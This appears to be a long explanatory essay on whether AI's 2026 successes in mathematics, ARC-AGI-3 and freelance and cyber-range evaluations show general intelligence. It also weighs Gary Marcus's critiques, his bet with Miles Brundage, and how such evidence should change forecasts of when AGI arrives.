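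ARC Prize builds each test around something that current models cannot do, so a score near zero at launch is partly a result of the design. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, which The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the designers took scores below 1 percent as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. The gap closed in less than six months, so launch scores are evidently a poor guide to how long a weakness will last. The rapid rise afterwards is unrepresentative too, because a published test with prize money attracts far more effort than an ordinary unfamiliar problem.

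ARC Prize said in advance that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI had arrived, and repeated this after Astra's result. The test's games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score and users' complaints that the model failed elsewhere. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a new idea, whereas the earlier tests required finding a rule that someone had already put there.

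## Do successes in mathematics carry over to open-ended work?

In 2026, AI systems solved a great many open problems in mathematics. Unlike the rules of an ARC game, the answers to these problems were not already known to anyone.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Huiberts (2026) counts 372 separate results in them in *This is normal bad work*. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof checkers by the next day.

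Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of steps for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

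On 24 November, OpenAI settled how fast anyone can multiply two large tables of numbers. For n × n tables, the school method takes about n³ steps, or a billion when n is 1,000. The fastest possible method takes about n^(9/4) steps, or about 5.6 million, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had expected that proving it was higher would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science.

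### How one of the proofs works

Experts can't yet follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it credible. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement from the October release, is a better case to examine because number theorists have analyzed its proof in detail.

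Both statements concern the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers s. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts as close to 1 as one likes. OpenAI's model proved that there are none with a real part above 7/8, and *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) records that the theorem also covers several families of related functions.

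The zeros control how far the number of primes up to x can differ from the standard estimate. If their largest real part is β, the error grows roughly like x to the power β. At x = 10²⁴, that is about 10¹² if β is 1/2 and about 10²¹ if β is 7/8.

One way to rule out zeros is to show that certain plus and minus signs nearly cancel. Give a number +1 if it is the product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is the product of an odd number, and 0 if any prime divides it more than once. So 6 gets +1, 30 gets −1 and 12 gets 0. These are the Möbius signs, and for the numbers from 1 to 10 they add up to −1. If the running total up to x never grows faster than about x to the power 7/8, there are no zeros beyond 7/8. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the October release, describes how the model bounded sums of this kind:

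1. It rewrote the sum with a standard formula that exchanges numbers for frequencies. This produced *Gauss sums* of order six, which are totals of points on a circle weighted by each number's relation to sixth powers.
2. It used a known identity to absorb the Möbius signs into Gauss sums of order three.
3. These are the coefficients of a highly symmetrical function that Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson had studied. The model used the function's symmetry to turn the factor of order six into one of order two.
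4. For order two, an existing inequality limits how large such sums can be on average. The general inequality for order three would have been too weak.

All the main ingredients were already in the literature. Only the third step seems to be new, since *What the Machine Invented* found no earlier use of that symmetry to bound Möbius sums. Alexander Dunn, who pioneered some of the techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts.

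People soon built on this result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the 7/8 bound, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol helping to search for better bounds. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), a human supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the human improved it, reaching the weaker bound of 599/600. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded these results about six weeks after the October release.

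The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also use older methods. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. It settles one with a standard argument about rank and the other by diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Aaronson's impression was that OpenAI's proof uses similar techniques. That suggests the result could be proved by building on existing mathematics, though people had not managed to do so in more than 40 years.

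### Does an open problem count as interpolation?

The answers to these problems could not have been in the training data. On matrix multiplication, a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have answered 2. But most of the individual steps in the quasi-Riemann proof were familiar, and the model found a combination that worked and carried it through 199 pages. The problem was new in its combination and length but not in its values, so the result is consistent with Marcus's 1998 argument. The looser claim that networks do badly on problems unlike those they trained on is much harder to defend.

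A critic's best reply is that the model recombined what people had written, searched on an enormous scale, and could use a program to check whether it had succeeded. All three claims are at least partly true.

Recombination describes the quasi-Riemann proof well. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Tim Gowers made a similar point about an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. He noted that the disproof relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he did not think any human should get credit for the solution. But the critics' argument depends on recombination being a narrow ability, and it wasn't narrow in the quasi-Riemann proof. *What the Machine Invented* lists about seven established ingredients. If number theorists had only 200 techniques to choose from, there would be over two trillion ways to pick seven,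 even before deciding how to fit them together. Something had to steer the model towards a promising combination that experts on those ingredients had not chosen.

As for search, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model succeeded or made progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent, so the published results alone give too favorable a picture. But attempting thousands of other problems doesn't make the quasi-Riemann hypothesis easier. Outsiders don't know how many approaches the model tried on that problem before it found one that worked, and a very large number would strengthen the critics' case.

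Automatic checking is the strongest part of the reply. A proof checker can't suggest a symmetrical function, but it can reject a bad argument, which gives a model reliable feedback in training and while it works on a problem. But this checking wasn't available for every manuscript. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a paper sceptical of the October release, reports that about 42 percent of the manuscripts had a Lean version. By then OpenAI had withdrawn at least three manuscripts and corrected 12 others.

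Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov is an older precedent for discounting such a success. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called OpenAI's September solution of another famous problem "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra are general-purpose models. Aaronson quotes three computer scientists who credit Astra with the main ideas for a faster way to find the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, a decades-old open problem. So one can usefully ask how well the same models do at other work.

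### What mathematicians still find lacking

The search for elliptic curves illustrates the limits. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, another solution in fractions, and more steps of this kind give infinitely many. The curve's *rank*, which is one in this case, is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all such solutions.

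Mathematicians took 18 years to get from an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 to one of rank at least 29. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days, using a fairly simple prompt to an internal version of Claude. In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li raised the record to 32, according to *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026).

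Quanta Magazine's November 2026 report, "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits", notes that these AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026), which sets out his construction, dates most of the work to 2006 and says that news of the AI results only prompted the write-up. The models extended a human method very quickly but did not answer the deeper question behind it, whether ranks have an upper limit, which is still open. This is fair evidence about one problem, but it does not show that AI can only find examples, since the matrix multiplication result includes a proof that no faster method exists.

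Experts disagree about how far the current methods will go, for example on P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. After the proof of VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow wrote that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, after the matrix result, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far away.

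Many mathematicians complain about the writing. *Primes between 8th powers?* calls most of the 722 manuscripts unreadable. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem should tell readers which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI's papers don't do this. In *oai-math-revised* (2026), Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues invited volunteers to rewrite the papers and fill in missing citations. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

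Lean checks a proof's logic but has no test for whether a reader will learn anything. So even within mathematics, AI is much better at the part a program can check than at the part it can't, and a lack of mathematical knowledge is an unlikely reason. (Huiberts has another explanation, that OpenAI simply doesn't care about its papers, in which case they say little about what the model could do if asked.)

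### Real freelance projects

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, in an October 2025 paper of that name, to measure how much paid work AI agents can do. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers a mean of about 29 hours and a median of 11.5. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the percentage of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

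The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5 percent. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra had scored 99.9 percent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but it completed only about a fifth of these ordinary commissions.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked at why the agents of 2025 failed. A project could fail in more than one way. The work was of poor quality in about 46 percent of the failures they examined, incomplete in 36 percent, unusable because of damaged or wrong files in 18 percent, and inconsistent from one file to another in 15 percent. One agent delivered a video that lasted seconds when the client had asked for minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did better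 at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. But those agents failed almost every project, so this breakdown is a poor guide to the 59 percent of projects that Fable 5.2 still fails.

The scoring also magnifies differences between models, because one bad part can sink a whole project. Suppose every project had ten parts, and an agent had to get each of them right independently:

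| Chance of getting each part right | Projects that pass |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.5% |
| 91.5% | 41% |
| 99% | 90% |

On this assumption, an agent whose score rose from 2.5 to 41 percent was already doing most parts acceptably at the start, and would still need to remove most of its remaining errors to become dependable. Real projects are messier, but the arithmetic is a reason not to conclude that the low 2025 score meant almost no ability, or that the later score meant an agent nearly half as capable as a freelancer.

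### Long work that a program can check

Agents have been much more successful at some other long jobs. "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date", published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes a test in which the two models had to break into a simulated company network that its designers had hardened and left without any deliberate way in. Both models succeeded without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

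Hobbyists have used AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's "Decompilation on Steroids" (October 2026) attributes this success to a computer's ability to automatically compare the result with the original game. Logo design has no such automatic check, because the result is judged by the client's reaction.

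### Four explanations of the gap

The same GPT-6 Astra thus broke into the network every time but satisfied the freelance clients' standard only about one time in five. There are at least four possible reasons, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing abstraction | Failures cluster in projects unlike anything in training, even where a program can check the result. Practice at one kind of project does little for other kinds. |
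| Lack of automatic reward | Success depends on how easily a program can check the work, more than on its difficulty or length. Adding a reliable check to a weak area soon raises scores there. |
| Perception and tools | Failures cluster in work with video, 3D models and specialist software. Better tools raise the score of an unchanged model. |
| Time | Within one kind of project, success falls as the hours a person would need go up. Better memory helps most on the longest projects. |

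Time can't be the whole explanation, given the 199-page proof and the reconstructed games. But it may matter more when an agent has no way to notice an early mistake. An agent rebuilding a game quickly finds out that a function doesn't match, while one designing a house can spend hours on a floor plan the client would have rejected immediately.

Weak perception probably accounts for some failures, such as the houses that changed between views. It may also explain the trouble language models had controlling the simulated humanoid. It doesn't explain why the mathematical papers are so hard to read, since those consist of text and formulas.

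The reward explanation fits the overall pattern best, because AI excels at proofs, break-ins and reconstructed code, and is weaker at design and exposition. But AI companies have put a great deal of effort into mathematics and programming, which could partly explain the pattern. The reward explanation also does not easily account for the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months on projects that no program can fully check. It is hard to tell from outside whether some of the skill from checkable work carries over or the companies have found ways to train on human or AI judgements of quality.

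Of the four explanations, missing abstraction looks the weakest after the year's results in mathematics. But critics can still object that the reward explanation doesn't account for why a model should need so much graded practice, when a freelancer learns a new client's taste from a handful of comments. Researchers could test this point, which is Chollet's point about efficiency, by giving an agent a kind of project it has never practised, having a client comment on each attempt, and counting how many attempts it needs before the client accepts the work. If it needs about as many as a freelancer does, the lack of automatic reward was a gap in its training, but if it needs thousands, the critics have found a weakness that success in mathematics had hidden.

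## What the argument has predicted, and what it means for AI forecasts

Many forecasters predict AGI by extending a trend. As an invented example, suppose that training an AGI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, that the largest training run so far used 10²⁶, and that the largest run quadruples in size every year. The largest run would then reach 10³⁰ in just under seven years. Other forecasters extend a benchmark score until it reaches the level of a human expert.

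Either way, the forecaster assumes that present methods can produce general intelligence if companies keep scaling them up. Critics such as Marcus can accept the trend and still reject that assumption. If they are right, a training run of 10³⁰ operations will produce a better version of today's models, and we can infer little about when AGI will arrive from the date when a company can afford that run.

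### How the dispute changes a forecast

A forecaster can account for the dispute by making a forecast for each possibility and weighting each by its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives a 50 percent chance that present methods are enough to reach AGI. If they are, she expects AGI around 2030, with a 70 percent chance that it arrives by 2032. If they aren't, somebody has to find a new method first, so she expects AGI around 2045, with a 10 percent chance by 2032. Her overall chance of AGI by 2032 is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 percent.

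An AI system then takes a difficult new test. She thinks it has a 60 percent chance of passing if present methods are enough and a 20 percent chance if they aren't. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if present methods are enough ÷ chance of the result if they aren't)

If the system passes, her odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1. If it fails, the ratio is 40 ÷ 80, so her odds fall to 1:2.

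| | Chance that present methods are enough | Average arrival date | Chance of AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | mid-2037 | 40% |
| The system passes | 75% | late 2033 | 55% |
| The system fails | 33% | 2040 | 30% |

People who agree on the result can still disagree about the ratio. A critic may think that a system could pass by searching through many answers and checking them, whether or not it can reason generally. If the critic puts the chance of a pass at 60 percent for a system that can reason generally and 50 percent for one that can't, the ratio is only 1.2, and a pass raises a prior probability of 50 percent to about 55 percent.

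The forecaster could also easily count the same evidence several times. If she tripled her odds for each of ten theorems that one model proved, she would end up at 59,049:1, even though the ten successes have largely the same cause.

The later date is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a view, named after the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. Such systems might find the missing method themselves. If that moved the later date from 2045 to 2035, the average before the test would be mid-2032. The forecast would then change little even if the critics were right about present methods.

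### Marcus's technical predictions

In a 2018 paper, Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. Most of the paper is hard to score as a forecast, because nine of its ten concerns include the words "thus far". He took a bigger risk when he wrote that "deep learning has little to offer" on common-sense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. Any leading chatbot now answers such questions easily, so that prediction failed. His concern that deep learning's answers "often cannot be fully trusted" has held up much better.

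In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He called scaling laws, the finding that performance improves predictably with size, mere observations that might not hold forever. He had tested GPT-3 with a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

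The March 2022 essay was wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stall, and a reader who took its title at face value would have been badly surprised by the next four years. Marcus told Communications of the ACM in 2025 that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That narrower claim has some support, since progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until reasoning models arrived. The essay also recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbols, and many of the strongest results since then have come from models that can run programs.

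That year Marcus also offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* because he also expected them to find such failures. But in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he predicted that larger models would stop making the mistakes that critics had found in smaller ones.

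Both sides were largely right because they were predicting different things. Old mistakes disappeared, and people kept finding new ones. The improvement doesn't show that making models larger fixed the old mistakes, since companies also changed their training methods. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus looked back at the 2022 essay and wrote that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns". Forecasters would have learned more if Marcus had predicted how often the next model would fail, and on which tasks.

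Marcus came closer to this on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when he suspected that it would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and do best where a program can check the answer. Astra later did far better at breaking into a computer network than at freelance projects. That is a good result for a prediction made within hours of the launch, although earlier models had already shown the same pattern.

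### The bet on ten tasks

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average.

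| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check |

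They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. Marcus had already suggested film comprehension as a challenge in 2018, so he hasn't changed his criteria on that point.

In September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten. This doesn't mean that Brundage is certain to lose, because the judges will ask whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Two of the ten look closer than they did in September:

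- *Checkable proofs.* Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with a Lean version. But the bet requires 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different areas of mathematics.
- *Discoveries.* The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the matrix multiplication result are major discoveries. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science here, and how much human involvement is too much.

Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games is weaker evidence for the video game task, since those games are small and simple. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs AI to complete all eight other tasks to win. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance of winning.

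A win for Brundage would be more informative than a win for Marcus. Both men agree that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But only six of the tasks are ordinary or expert ones, so AI must also do at least two that hardly any human can do. Marcus could therefore win even if a system matched most people at most work.

### Two sceptics who changed their minds

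Chollet wrote in December 2017 that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech, where it had helped most. He limited the remark to those areas, so the later success of language models does not contradict it. In 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, after accepting that reasoning models could adapt to new problems. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, he expected a leading model to master it in about a year, depending on how hard companies targeted it, but it took only about six months.

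In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI working without human help would not be writing number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, more than three years early. No model had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon.

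Litt had also assumed that a model able to write one such paper could write any of them, but he no longer does. He describes the models' best work as "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". In his view, the models still lack many of a mathematician's skills but are so far ahead of people in other ways that they can sometimes do without them. Critics should therefore be careful about inferring from a missing skill that a task is out of reach, and optimists about inferring from one success that a model has the skills a person would have used.

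### Optimistic forecasts that have come due

Marcus's 2022 essay, his *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* and a list on the forum LessWrong, *2025 in AI predictions*, record several dated forecasts from the other side:

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists "within five years", so stop training them | By 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist |
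| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2021 | In a few years, computers that think will read legal documents and give medical advice | Chatbots now do both, with mistakes |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI, 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025 | In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | False by September 2025, according to the list |
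| An anonymous forecaster, 2025 | 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, by the end of the year | 37.2% at the time; 74.2% in November 2026 |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence that year, or "next year for sure" | In November 2026 the best agent completed 41% of the freelance projects |

Forecasts of particular abilities have mostly come true late or in part. For example, AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei's forecast was more accurate for his own industry than for programming in general. But the amount of code can be a misleading measure. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study which found that coding agents produce more code but not more finished software, because people still have to review the code.

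Forecasts of AGI itself have done worse, partly because forecasters move the dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Amodei predicted something like AGI in two to three years, then gave the same estimate 20 months later. Other forecasts are too hedged to be proven wrong. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", a claim that would still be true if AGI arrived in 2050. Fortune also points out that such predictions help justify enormous spending on computers.

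The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, sets a better example because it checks its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that computing was growing mostly on pace but that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had said. It also estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If so, much of that year's progress came from something other than bigger training runs, which is a problem for forecasts based on their size alone.

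### What researchers expect

The best-known survey on this question accompanied AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About 60 percent expected that at least half of the methods required would be symbolic. The panel named long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events among the weaknesses of current systems.

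This does support the critics, with two reservations. Of the 475 participants, 67 percent came from universities, where fewer researchers work on the largest models. They also answered before nearly all of the 2026 results, and some may have changed their minds since, as Litt did.

Someone can also doubt present methods and still expect AGI within a few decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of* high-level machine intelligence. Asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they answered 2116. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend at least as much on the wording of the question as on what people know about AI.

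The 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked a much narrower group. Commenters noted that people who lead organisations concerned with dangerous AI are likely to expect AGI sooner than other experts do. The survey therefore can't show whether the researchers of 2025 have changed their minds. Finding that out would require asking a similar group the same question again.

### Marcus's financial predictions are a separate matter

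Marcus has also predicted since 2023 that the AI business would disappoint investors. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, he wrote that the revenue "isn't there yet, and might never come", when it was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The revenue has since come, and Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter. But Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, and Marcus had also predicted that competition would keep profits low.

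In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. He now thinks a bubble is bursting, and cites six-month share price falls of 29 percent for the chip maker Nvidia and 54 percent for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

The revenue and the falling shares are weak evidence of how neural networks generalise. Marcus expected price wars because companies were using similar techniques on similar data, and that could happen even if their models reasoned perfectly. He blames part of the recent fall on a change of leadership at Nvidia. Reliability does connect the financial claims to the technical ones, since customers may not pay for a system they have to keep checking. But a company can make money from a limited tool or lose money on a very capable one, so financial news should change a forecast of AGI very little.

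### Could any result refute either side?

If critics label every failed system a language model and every successful one a hybrid, no result can count against their argument. In a 2022 essay, Marcus was already counting AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 as hybrids, so he did not invent his very broad definition to explain Astra. But he also says in that essay that embeddings, the lists of numbers with which networks represent words, "look remarkably like symbols". If that were enough, every language model would be a hybrid. Marcus avoids this by also requiring operations that process the symbols as algebra does, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a large network contains such operations.

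His predictions for 2029 leave him a similar way to avoid being proved wrong. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his forecast that "pure LLMs" will still hallucinate, with the note that "alternative architectures may do better". If nobody still sells a pure language model in 2029, that forecast can't be tested. A standard can also be clear but too strict to be useful. In *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, Marcus said he would have been impressed by a model that went a week without people finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors". With millions of people looking, even a system far more reliable than any human might not pass.

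The bet with Brundage avoids these problems because AI systems of any design count. But it therefore tests when general AI will arrive, not whether neural networks can achieve it alone. If a model that writes and runs programs does eight of the tasks, Marcus will lose the bet but can still say he was right about hybrids.

Optimists, too, can avoid being proved wrong. When a model fails, they can say that the next one will be larger. They can also declare success without a test. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" and suggested that people might look back on that moment as its beginning. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a claim about history, not a measurement. To make the case for scaling testable, its supporters would have to name a task, a date and an amount of computing power, and say which changes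 to the training would no longer count as scaling.

Both sides could do this before ARC-AGI-4 comes out, which is due in early 2027. Each could write down how likely a leading model is to score above 50 percent within six months, with and without the ability to run programs. If the optimists said 60 percent and the critics said 20, a model reaching that score would favor the optimists' view by a factor of three, as in the invented example. If both said 60, the same result would not help a forecaster choose between them, however impressive it looked.
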